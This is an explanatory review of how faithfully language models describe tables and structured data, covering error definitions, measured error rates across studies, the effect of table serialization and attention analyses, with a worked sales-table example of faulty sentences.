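# How faithfully language models put structured data and tables into words

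## The task and what counts as a faithful description

Data-to-text generation produces sentences that describe structured input, such as a table, a record or a set of facts. Environment Canada used an early system for weather forecasts at the start of the 1990s, and companies now use the technique for financial summaries, product descriptions and medical notes. Readers often never see the underlying data, so they have little chance of noticing a wrong number. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2022) report an industry panel's warning that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and stop using it.

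In table question answering, a closely related task, a system answers a question in ordinary language from the contents of a table. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide the questions into retrieval questions, which only require finding the right cell, and reasoning questions, which need a further step such as a sum or a comparison. Most test sets use questions with short answers, such as a name or a number, because a program can compare these with a reference answer. People who analyse data often want answers of several sentences, which makes the task much like describing a table. The remaining difference is that a question determines what the answer has to contain, whereas a request to describe a table leaves much of that open.

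For decades programmers wrote data-to-text systems by hand. A typical program selected the facts worth reporting, planned the sentences, then filled in templates or applied rules of grammar. Handwritten rules determined where each number went, so a programmer could trace an error and fix it. These systems were laborious to build, and their prose varied little. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, notes that high-stakes domains still rely on templates and rules because language models are not faithful enough to the data.

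Neural systems replaced the stages with a single network, which learned from pairs of data and human-written text. They wrote more fluently, but Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, describe the best of them as prone to omitting or inventing facts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need no such pairs. A user pastes in a table and asks for a description. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) returns to rules, with a rule-based generator that language models wrote as program code. Annotators checked its output on 100 small sets of facts and found no invented facts. On the same inputs, they found unsupported facts in 5 percent of texts from a prompted model, Llama 3.3, and 40 percent of texts from BART, an older neural model. The program and Llama 3.3 each left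 something out in 6 percent of cases. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent, and most tables are harder than these inputs, but the gap between BART and the other two is too wide to be chance.

### A sales table and seven faulty sentences

The table below gives the revenue of an imaginary company in four regions, in thousands of euros.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
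| North | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| South | 950 | 893 |
| East | 2,400 | 2,448 |
| West | 610 | 671 |

The regional figures add up to 5,160 in 2024 and 5,332 in 2025, a rise of 172, or 3.3 percent. None of these four numbers appears in the table, so anyone reporting them has to calculate them.

A language model reads text as one long sequence, so a table has to be turned into a sequence first, a step called serialization. Row by row, the sales table begins `Region; 2024; 2025. North; 1,200; 1,320. South; 950; 893.` Column by column, it begins `2024: North 1,200, South 950, East 2,400, West 610. 2025: North 1,320`. Both versions hold the same facts but place different items side by side. In the first, the two figures for the North are neighbours, but the heading "2025" gets further from its figures with every row. In the second, each figure is closer to its year, but the two figures for the North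 are four entries apart. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) reports experiments in which models recovered relations more reliably when the format kept the related items close together. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither Markdown nor JSON, two common ways of writing tables as text, is best across all models and datasets.

This sentence is faithful to the table: "Revenue across the four regions rose by 3.3 percent, from €5,160,000 in 2024 to €5,332,000 in 2025, although the South declined." To confirm it, a reader needs two sums, a division and one comparison. The sentences below read just as well, but all are faulty.

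| Error | Faulty sentence | What the table gives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row | Revenue in the South was €671,000 in 2025. | 671 belongs to the West; the South had 893 |
| Wrong column | Revenue in the West was €610,000 in 2025. | 610 is the figure for 2024; 2025 has 671 |
| Omitted region | Revenue in 2025 was €1,320,000 in the North, €2,448,000 in the East and €671,000 in the West. | The South's 893 is missing |
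| Wrong total | The four regions together brought in €5,232,000 in 2025. | The sum is 5,332 |
| Wrong unit | Revenue in the North was €1,320 in 2025. | The figures are in thousands |
| False "all" | Revenue grew in all four regions. | The South fell from 950 to 893 |
| Added cause | Revenue in the South fell from €950,000 to €893,000 because a large customer left. | The table holds no causes |

The omission counts as an error only if the task was to report every region. The same three regions would be exactly the right answer to "Which regions had more revenue in 2025 than in 2024?"

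Researchers who annotate errors usually use broader classes. The annotators in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) marked each faulty stretch of text as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. Under that scheme, the added cause is not checkable, and most of the other sentences contain an incorrect fact. The missing South is hard to annotate because there is no stretch of text to mark.

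None of the seven sentences is an example of the "misleading" class. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives one from a basketball report, in which a sentence naming the Grizzlies' leading scorer is followed by one saying that Isaiah Thomas added 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A milder example, based on the sales table, would be "The North stood out with growth of 10 percent." The region and percentage are right, but the West also grew by 10 percent. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

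### Faithful, grounded, true and complete

A text is faithful if every statement in it follows from the data the system received. It is grounded if it mentions only values and names found in the table, true if it matches the world, and complete if it contains every record and value the task required. In everyday use "accurate" can mean any of these, which causes trouble because a text can have one property and lack another.

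The wrong-row sentence is grounded but unfaithful. "South", "671" and "2025" all appear in the table, so a program that only looked them up would find no error. The same program would reject the correct total, because 5,332 is not in any cell. Under a strict definition of grounding, a faithful sentence can therefore fail if it contains a calculated figure.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, measured how much grounding and accuracy can differ. They had four open-weight models write up to 20 statements about each of 100 small synthetic tables, using words such as "all" and "most", and had each model write a program to test its own statements. The statements of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were 100 percent grounded but only 48.7 percent accurate, meaning true of the table. The programs were somewhat too harsh. On a sample of 30 tables, they accepted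 47 percent of that model's statements, while human annotators accepted 56 percent. Even by the human count, nearly half the statements were wrong, although almost every name and number in them was real. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 99.5 percent on grounding and 93.8 percent on accuracy, so a ranking by grounding alone would have placed it slightly below Llama 3.1 8B.

Faithfulness to a table differs from truth when the table is wrong or leaves something out. If a clerk typed 671 for the West where the books had 617, the sentence "Revenue in the West was €671,000 in 2025" is faithful but false. If a model writes that revenue in the South fell because a large customer left, the sentence may be true, but it is unfaithful if the table doesn't give that cause, and the next cause the model adds may be wrong. A manager reading the report ultimately cares about truth, but someone who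 has only the table and the text can check only faithfulness.

Completeness is separate from faithfulness, grounding and truth. The sentence that skips the South is incomplete, but its three figures are correct, so it is faithful and grounded, and it is also true if the books are right. A report that lists all four regions and swaps two of the figures is complete but unfaithful.

### Which follows from which

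Dušek and Kasner call a text correct if it mentions all and only the input facts. It contains a hallucination if it says something that does not follow from the data, and an omission if some of the data do not follow from the text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "hallucination" for generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. It separates output that contradicts the source from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

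*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) argues that each analysis groups together errors that carry different risks, and it combines the two analyses. If D is the data and T is the text, D ⊨ T means that T follows from D, so T cannot be false when D is true. We can then classify every text by answering two questions.

| Does T follow from D? | Does D follow from T? | Result |
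|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Text and data match |
| Yes | No | Text too weak (omission) |
| No | Yes | Text too strong (hallucination) |
| No | No | Contradiction if D ⊨ not-T; otherwise text and data are independent |

If the task is to report every region's 2025 revenue, the sentence with the omitted region is too weak. D consists of four facts: North 1,320, South 893, East 2,448, West 671. T contains only the North, East and West figures. T follows from D, because T cannot be false if D is true. But D does not follow from T, because T could be true even if the South's revenue were 500 or zero.

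In the example with the added cause, suppose the task is to describe the South's row. The data D contains two facts, 950 in 2024 and 893 in 2025. The text T repeats both and adds that the fall happened because a customer left. D follows from T, because T can't be true unless both figures are right. But T doesn't follow from D, since the figures could be right even if every customer stayed and the company cut its prices, so the text is too strong. If T contained only the claim about the customer, neither would follow from the other, and text and data would be independent.

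The scheme correctly classes the other five faulty sentences as contradicting the data, but it does not distinguish a wrong row from a wrong unit. These errors need different repairs, so a list of error kinds remains useful alongside the scheme. The scheme also ignores how the table was serialized for the model. Van Deemter considers serialization an almost trivial step, which is fair for a definition, since every format carries the same facts, but not for predicting how often a model will make mistakes. Calò has since tried the scheme with human annotators and language models in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*.

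Van Deemter acknowledges that the account applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should still follow from its data, but readers need not be able to reconstruct the data from it. Under the account, even the faithful sentence about the 3.3 percent rise would count as too weak, because the figures for the individual regions cannot be recovered from it. For tasks that involve selection, Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only for hallucinations or, where the selection is explicit, running both checks against the selected facts.

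Vague words are harder to judge. Readers may disagree about whether a day above 22 degrees Celsius is "warm", or whether the East's growth from 2,400 to 2,448 is "modest". Onderková gives the example of "fresh breeze", which means a definite range of wind speeds to a meteorologist but not to most other people. Figures of speech and implications raise a similar problem. Van Deemter wants them interpreted before the text is compared with the data, so that a phrase like "wall-to-wall sunshine" isn't taken literally and counted as a hallucination.

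The scheme also does not measure how large or harmful an error is. A text that omits one region and a text that omits three both count as too weak. Errors that are logically alike can also differ in harm. Reiter points out that in a summary of a medical consultation, it is a serious error to report falsely that the patient was vomiting, and a less serious one to report falsely that the patient's wife was.

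Other inferences are very likely right but not certain. "The company's revenue was €5,332,000 in 2025" follows from the sales table only if the company has no fifth region. Most readers would assume this without noticing, but by strict logic the sentence is too strong. Onderková and Dušek looked for such gaps in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, using statements that people had written about Wikipedia tables. They translated the statements into formal queries and ran them against the tables, which confirmed about 80 percent. They then examined by hand 20 cases that seemed to lack an assumption. Ten came from badly formed queries and six from errors in the statements, and only the remaining four lacked an assumption. In one of those four, the last row of the table was labelled "total", which a human reader skips when counting records but a literal count includes.

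## How often generated descriptions contain errors

Researchers have reported errors in anywhere from a few percent to more than 90 percent of generated descriptions. The rates differ partly because older models made more mistakes. They also differ because some researchers count faulty claims and others count faulty texts, many ignore omissions, and a one-sentence description offers fewer chances for error than a five-day weather forecast.

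### Open models on fresh data

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, wanted data that the models could not have seen in training, so they downloaded new records from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. The records covered weather, phone specifications, ice hockey matches, health statistics over time, and basic facts about people, companies, countries and films, with 100 test records for each of these five domains. Three small open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each wrote a paragraph about every record and were told to add nothing that was not in the data. A hundred crowdworkers then marked errors in the 2,000 texts as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

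| Model | Texts with any error | Texts with an incorrect fact | Errors per text | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 53.2% | 3.18 | 84 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.85 | 115 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 46.8% | 2.58 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 38.0% | 1.39 | 85 |

The paper's headline result is that, on average, 81 percent of the three open models' texts contain errors. That figure includes additions that annotators could not check, misleading wording, and problems with style or relevance. If we count only statements that contradict the data, the share drops to about half. Whether Llama 2 or Mistral did worse depends on the measure. Llama 2 produced more faulty texts, but Mistral made more errors per text, partly because it wrote more.

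Some of the errors were gross. Given a hockey match that Kristall Saratov lost 1–5 at home, Llama 2 wrote that Saratov had won with a final score of 1–5 and had led for the entire game. All four models are now obsolete, and nobody should use these percentages to predict what a current model will do. The differences between domains are still instructive. These are the figures for GPT-3.5:

| Domain | Tokens per text | Texts with any error | Errors per text |
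|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 113 | 75% | 2.57 |
| Phone descriptions | 130 | 57% | 1.38 |
| Ice hockey reports | 84 | 76% | 1.43 |
| Health chart captions | 62 | 57% | 1.07 |
| Descriptions of people, companies, countries and films | 36 | 38% | 0.52 |

The shortest texts had the fewest errors, but length only partly explains the differences. Hockey reports were more likely to contain an error than phone descriptions, even though the phone descriptions were the longest texts. This is probably because a phone description mostly repeats values from a list, while a forecast or match report has to combine many values.

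The kind of error also changed with the domain. In the short descriptions of people, companies, countries and films, Llama 2 averaged 0.15 incorrect facts per text and 1.59 that annotators could not check. These records held between two and ten facts, and the model added details to them. For example, its description of the company Driven Brands listed brands that the annotator could not find in the data.

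### Rules, neural networks and language models

Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) counted omissions, which Kasner and Dušek did not, and compared types of system in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*. They tested three rule-based systems, ten older neural systems and two large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Each system described 30 inputs of one to seven facts, written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Take It Off, producer, Wharton Tiers". Fifteen annotators marked omitted content in the input and added or repeated content in the text.

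| Type of system | Omissions per fact | Additions per fact | Repetitions per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| Older neural | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Large language model | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

The language models added the most and repeated themselves the least. They left out slightly less than the older neural systems and more than the rule-based ones. But the language-model row is based on 60 texts from two obsolete models, and systems of the same type can differ more than the types themselves do. The rule-based systems made between 27 and 36 errors each and the older neural systems between 25 and 86, so the most accurate system was a neural one.

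The rule-based systems had nearly one addition for every five facts, even though such systems cannot make up facts. The instructions to annotators probably explain much of this. Annotators had to mark both an omission and an addition if a text said "youth team" where the data had "youth club", or if it shortened a hotel's name. If a whole fact was missing, they marked its subject, relation and object as three separate omissions. Most readers would call the first two cases harmless and the third a single error.

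One of the paper's main findings is that, across the 15 systems, those with more omissions also had more additions, with a correlation of 0.715. Huidrom and colleagues suggest a common cause, perhaps that neural systems compensate for content they fail to express. But the same convention of counting one piece of wording as two errors would also raise the correlation.

Huidrom and colleagues' annotators marked 26 additions in 30 texts by GPT-3.5. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, only 5 percent of Llama 3.3's texts had unsupported facts. Llama 3.3 is a newer model, but the annotation rules also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to model progress alone.

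### From one claim to a whole text

If a text makes n claims, each claim is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole text is right with probability pⁿ. For 20 claims that are each right 98 percent of the time, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About a third of such texts therefore contain at least one error, even though only one claim in 50 is wrong. The table gives the share of texts with an error for other values of n and p.

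| Each claim is right | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% of the time | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% of the time | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 99% of the time | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

A model that makes 20 claims per text would have to get 99.95 percent of its claims right for 99 in 100 texts to be free of errors.

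In the experiment by Eida and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B had an accuracy of 93.8 percent, which means an average of 1.2 false statements in a full list of 20. If errors were independent, only 28 percent of its full lists would be free of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, with an accuracy of 48.7 percent, fewer than one list in a million would be. The tables had just 15 rows, so the errors did not come from handling very large tables.

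Errors are rarely independent, though. If each text contains 20 claims and 98 percent of all claims are correct, the average text has 0.4 errors, however they are distributed. If every faulty text had exactly one error, 40 percent of texts would be faulty, but if every claim in a faulty text were wrong, only 2 percent would be.

Kasner and Dušek's figures allow a rough check on how much errors cluster. If errors were spread across texts at random, with an average of m per text, a fraction of about e⁻ᵐ would contain none. GPT-3.5 made an average of 2.57 errors per weather forecast, so 92 percent of forecasts should have contained at least one. The annotators found errors in only 75 percent, which suggests that the errors were clustered. For the short descriptions of people, companies, countries and films, the same calculation predicts errors in 41 percent, close to the observed 38 percent,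 so there was little clustering.

In one of Mistral's forecasts, for the German town of Niemegk, the annotator marked one error on each of the first two days and nine across the remaining three, including errors in temperature, rainfall and wind. This suggests that errors may cluster because a model that starts using the wrong part of the data can get a whole run of values wrong. Differences between annotators also produce clusters, because a strict annotator marks many errors in a text that a lenient one would pass.

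Using the error rate per claim to estimate how many texts contain errors will therefore usually overstate the number of faulty texts and understate how many errors each one contains. Someone looking up one figure in a report needs the rate per claim, but a company that sends out reports without reading them needs to know how many contain any error at all.

### Long inputs in English and Irish

Most test sets for data-to-text generation have short inputs, so they provide little evidence about long reports. For *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*, Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) collected 537 sets of facts about cities and people, with 8 to 69 facts in each. They evaluated texts for 21 of these sets, which averaged 35 facts each. If a system stated each fact correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, about half of its 35-fact texts would contain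 at least one error.

The systems included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several open models and a rule-based generator called FORGe. One of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, wrote texts for comparison. Two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then graded every text from 1 to 7 on omissions, additions, grammar and fluency. Readers can't work out from these grades how often errors occurred, because an average of 6 could mean one minor error in every text or a few very bad texts among many perfect ones.

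The grades of the largest models fell only moderately as the inputs grew. These models were better at including all the input data than at avoiding additions to it. Avoiding additions was the only criterion on which the human writer and FORGe matched or beat them in both languages. In Irish, GPT-4.1 scored worse on additions than every other system except a small model adapted for Irish.

The lengths of the texts fit this pattern. For the same facts in English, the human writer used 191 words on average, GPT-4.1 used 279 and Claude 315. In Irish, GPT-4.1 used 320 words and the human writer 190. Longer texts are not necessarily less faithful, but the data contained no additional facts to fill the extra words. FORGe was about as brief as the human writer. Its weakness was that it left out some facts on larger inputs because it could not express them in Irish.

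To check the judges, Osuji and colleagues cut 10, 30 or 50 percent of the sentences from the end of the human texts, and the grade for omissions fell as they cut more. But even the smallest cut removes three or four facts from a typical text, so the check doesn't show that the judges would notice a single missing fact. Claude was also grading its own work. The results are good evidence that large models can handle long inputs without a severe drop in quality, though they don't reliably show how many errors remain.

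### Newer tables and newer models

A model can lower its error rate by attempting less. In *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025), four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, wrote short statements about Wikipedia tables, and crowdworkers marked the errors. With the same mix of topics, the models made fewer errors on tables from February to May 2025, which were too new to be in their training data, than on an older set that they might have memorised. The researchers had expected the models to do worse on the new tables.

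This was partly because the models tended to write simpler, more cautious statements about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D". On the older tables they wrote statements that require counting, such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%". When Onderková and colleagues replaced the mostly sporting tables with an even mix of sport, politics, culture and other topics, errors increased. The models also misread what some tables were about. Given a list of the awards won by the film *Bird*, one model wrote that it had won the most awards of any film at the festival, but the table included no other films.

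Error rates can also leave out failed attempts. On the mixed tables, the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produced no valid output in 5 to 10 percent of cases. Eida and colleagues also lost some tables because models reached their output limit before writing any statements. A missing text contains no false claims, so error rates make the models look more reliable than a user would find them.

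Work on longer summaries has moved towards scoring claims one at a time. *TabFaith* (Bukkapatnam and Mehta, 2026) checks the claims in table summaries against the cells, focusing on errors in numbers, relations, comparisons and time. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to financial reports, where the figures are in tables and the explanations are in the surrounding text. A language model rates how well the report supports each claim, and the average rating gives a score out of 100. When GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, summarised whole reports directly, it scored 69 on one set and 68 on another. It scored 79 and 71 with a procedure that first extracts claims and links each figure to its explanation.

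The scores are useful for comparing methods on the same reports, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a reader will meet. They don't imply that about 30 percent of the claims in the direct summaries were false, because the ratings give partial credit. TextRank, a much simpler program that only copies sentences out of the report, scored 66 and 63. Copied sentences can mislead out of context, but they can hardly misstate their source a third of the time.

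GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. Some recent papers test much older models. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) included GPT-2, from 2019. The study is about diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several passes, whereas most language models write from left to right.

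One study annotated 30 one-sentence descriptions per model. Of the descriptions by LLaDA, a diffusion model, 47 percent were faithful, while none by GPT-2 or the similar GPT-Neo were. This difference is weak evidence about diffusion as a method, because LLaDA is nearly 70 times the size of GPT-2. After further training on the task, LLaDA's share fell to 27 percent, but a drop from 14 texts to 8 out of 30 could easily be chance. The error categories are also hard to interpret, because together with the faithful texts they add up to 120 percent for LLaDA and 90 percent for GPT-2.

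The design of the task probably caused some of the errors. Merimi and colleagues gave the models only selected cells from each table. One input contained the year 2016, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn, but no actor. The human-written reference names Alma Jodorowsky as the actor, while LLaDA named Maisie Williams. The prompt's examples came from the same collection of references, so some of them may have shown the model that a good description includes a name missing from the data. A faithful answer, such as "Evelyn is a role in the 2016 film *Kids in Love*", would not have looked much like the reference.

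## How a model finds a cell, and why it picks the wrong row or column

To report that revenue in the South was €893,000 in 2025, a model has to find the cell where the row "South" meets the column "2025". A person can look along the row and down the column, but a language model has only the serialized table and must work out from the order of the tokens which figures share a row or a column.

### From grid to sequence

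Here is the sales table in two forms. Neither repeats a label, unlike the earlier column-by-column version, which had the region beside every figure.

```
Row by row
Region | 2024 | 2025
North | 1,200 | 1,320
South | 950 | 893
East | 2,400 | 2,448
West | 610 | 671

Column by column
Region: North | South | East | West
2024: 1,200 | 950 | 2,400 | 610
2025: 1,320 | 893 | 2,448 | 671
```

The line breaks help a human reader, but for the model a line break is just another token.

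| Form | What stays together | What the model must infer from position | Likely slip for the South in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by row | A region and its figures | The year of each figure | 950 (right row, wrong column) |
| Column by column | A year and its figures | The region of each figure | 1,320 or 2,448 (right column, wrong row) |

In the row-by-row form, a model can find "South", but the two figures that follow appear without their years. The model has to match the third entry on that line with the third entry in the heading, which is easy with three columns and much harder with sixty. In the column-by-column form, the line starts with the year, but the model has to know that the South comes second in the list of regions.

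Blank cells make a figure's position unreliable. *TableVision* (2026) describes this in scans of historical tables, where text-recognition software outputs nothing for a blank cell and every later figure in the row moves one column to the left. If the South's 2024 figure were missing, the line would read `South | 893`, and 893 would seem to belong to 2024. People misplace figures too. A typist who copied the tables by hand misplaced 72, of which 69 belonged in another row of the same column, usually an adjacent row.

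Some formats repeat labels, so the model has less to infer. JSON gives the column name with every value, as in `{"Region": "South", "2024": 950, "2025": 893}`. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), models answered questions slightly more accurately from JSON than from Markdown or LaTeX, which name each column once. They did worse with JSON when a question required an ordered computation across several rows, perhaps because the repeated names take up so much of the text.

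Merged cells cause a different problem. A financial table might have one merged heading, "Revenue", above two columns, "Q1" and "Q2". Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, point out that standard Markdown and CSV (comma-separated values) cannot record that the heading covers both columns. HTML and LaTeX can, but they need more tokens. Kim and colleagues added a few symbols to Markdown, including one that marks a cell as a continuation of the cell to its left. Across five models, accuracy was about the same with this format as with HTML, and the format used fewer tokens.

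### Tall tables and wide tables

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* measures how much it matters whether a table is written row by row or column by column. The researchers generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, and wrote each table both ways. The column-by-column form put each heading beside its own values. Three small models then had to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another. On the sales table, such a question would be "What is the value in column 2025 for the row where column Region equals South?" Each model answered 300 questions for every combination of shape and form.

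The table shows which form gave more correct answers, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | Row by row, 42.3 | Row by row, 1.3 | Column by column, 39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | Row by row, 51.7 | Row by row, 6.0 | Column by column, 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Row by row, 54.0 | Column by column, 17.7 | Column by column, 59.0 |

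Writing by rows worked far better on tall tables, as did writing by columns on wide tables. On the square tables, the differences for the two Qwen models are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also traced each wrong answer to the cell it came from. When Qwen Coder read the widest tables row by row, 69 percent of its answers came from the right row but only 4 percent from the right column, and 2.7 percent were correct. Random picks would have hit the right row 25 percent of the time and the right column 1.6 percent of the time. So the model usually found the right row but then chose a value from it almost at random. When it read the tallest tables column by column, the pattern reversed, with 77 percent of answers from the right column and 7 percent from the right row.

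Nearly all the wrong answers were real values from the table, so they were grounded but unfaithful.

The paper calls this pattern relational locality, meaning that each format keeps one relation together and leaves the other to depend on matching positions. A further experiment with 16 table shapes estimated how adding rows or columns affects accuracy. In tables written by rows, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. A model that was right half the time would be right 29 percent of the time with twice the columns and 44 percent with twice the rows. In tables written by columns, doubling the rows lowered the odds more than doubling the columns did.

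Averaged over all 16 shapes, accuracy was almost the same for the two forms, at 34.0 percent for rows and 36.4 percent for columns. A benchmark that reported only the average would have shown no effect of format. When the researchers wrote the tables column by column but put all the headings at the top, accuracy fell to 6.0 percent. Most of the benefit of the column form therefore came from having each heading next to its values.

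If closeness matters in tables, it should also matter outside them. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen Coder a list of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple" and asked which value two groups shared. With 16 values per group, accuracy fell from 33 percent when each group's records were together to 11 percent when the groups were fully interleaved. With 8 values per group, it fell from 36 to 24 percent.

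This is causal evidence that format affects accuracy, because each pair of prompts contained the same table and the same question. It is weaker evidence about natural tables, because the headings were random strings and the models could not use their meaning. In a real table, a model can tell a date from a price without counting columns. Meaning helps less when columns look alike, as the columns for the two years do in the sales table.

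The results may also explain part of an earlier finding. *MMTU* (2025) tested whether leading models of the time could retrieve a fact planted in one cell of a large real table, and accuracy quickly fell below 50 percent beyond about 25 columns. If those tables were written row by row, as is usual, some of the difficulty came from the format and not from the number of columns.

### Attention, layer by layer

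Inside a model, information passes between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each position the model computes a vector called a query, and it compares this with a vector called a key for every token it can see. If q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the length of these vectors, token j gets the weight

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

The weights add up to 1, and the model combines information from the tokens in proportion to them. It repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many attention heads that have their own queries and keys. To answer the question about the South, the model has to pick up 893 somewhere in these layers, rather than 950 or 671. The formula doesn't refer to rows or columns, so the model has to learn to recognise them.

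In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) followed this process in 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions and statements about tables. They used entropy to measure how widely the models spread their attention over a table. The formula is H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is token j's share of the attention that goes to the table. If each of the sales table's 15 cells, including the headings, were one token, the entropy would be 2.7 for attention spread evenly over all the cells, 0.69 for attention split evenly between two cells, and zero for attention on one cell.

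Wang and colleagues found three phases. In the early layers, attention covers the whole table. In the middle layers, entropy falls and attention settles on a few cells. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", these were the cell "China" and the heading "Gold". In the late layers, attention spreads out a little again, but the table contributes more to the model's output. The researchers measured contribution separately from attention because a token can receive a lot of attention but pass on little information, as the general instructions at the start of the prompt did.

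To test whether the model needs these phases, Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter had little effect on the Llama-family models. One of them, TAMA, lost 6.5 points, compared with 58.8 when the first quarter was blocked. The Qwen-family models had large drops in accuracy whichever quarter was blocked, so the idea that late layers only amplify what earlier layers have found fits Llama better than Qwen.

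This is an intervention, so it shows that the models need access to the table in those layers. It doesn't show that attending to the wrong cell causes wrong answers, because it blocked the whole table at once. A direct test would shift attention from one cell to another and check whether the answer changed.

The evidence on that question is only correlational. For each of 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in the middle layers. When the correct cell was on the list, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 71.2 percent. The correct cell was missing from the list for 52.8 percent of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4 percent of Qwen's. Llama therefore made almost half its errors even though it had attended to the correct cell. A list of 20 cells is also a generous criterion, because it would cover the entire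 sales table.

Reordering a table's rows and columns can shift a model's attention. *The Power of Order* (2026) searches for orders that make a model fail without changing the table's content. In one example, about attendance at sports competitions, reordering cut attention to the right competition by a factor of more than four and to the right figure by a factor of more than three. The new order caused both the shift in attention and the wrong answer, but the shift may not have caused the wrong answer.

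*From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' attention with human judgement. The researchers marked the relevant cells for 1,600 questions and calculated how often a relevant cell received more attention than an irrelevant one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. Qwen3 8B, which reads from left to right, scored 62 percent, and the diffusion model LLaDA, which can attend in both directions, scored 68 percent. LLaDA's score also varied about half as much as Qwen3's when the researchers reordered the rows. Both scores are low enough that attention is a poor guide to which cells a model used, and the researchers call it a proxy, not a complete causal explanation.

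There is some evidence that models track position in a table. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports patterns of activity in Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic, that correspond to row and column numbers in Markdown tables. The researchers did not test whether Haiku uses these patterns to answer questions. Wang and colleagues found that the attention heads most active on tables overlap with heads already known to copy information from ordinary text. If models look up cells with the same mechanisms they use for prose, it would make sense that they do better when a label is close to its value.

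### Row numbers and the header

A model asked for "revenue in the South in 2025" has two labels to match, but to find "the cell in row 1, column 2" it has to count rows and columns. *NeedleInATable* (2025) tests the two abilities separately, because a model can be good at matching words and still have a poor understanding of the table's layout.

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities across formats in *TABVERSE*. They wrote the same 629 tables in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, made images of each version, and ran 17 models on them. The scores below are the percentage of exactly correct answers, with text input, to questions that specified a row or column by number.

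| Model | Task | HTML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Name a column | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Read one cell | 86.0 | 34.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | List a whole row | 84.4 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Name a column | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Read one cell | 79.0 | 67.1 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | List a whole row | 59.9 | 49.8 | 5.9 |

When the models saw images instead, none listed more than 12 percent of rows correctly. These low scores don't necessarily mean that models understand columns but not rows, because naming a column takes only one heading, while listing a row takes every value in it, in the required layout. Ahsan and colleagues marked an answer wrong even if its only error was an extra vertical bar at the end.

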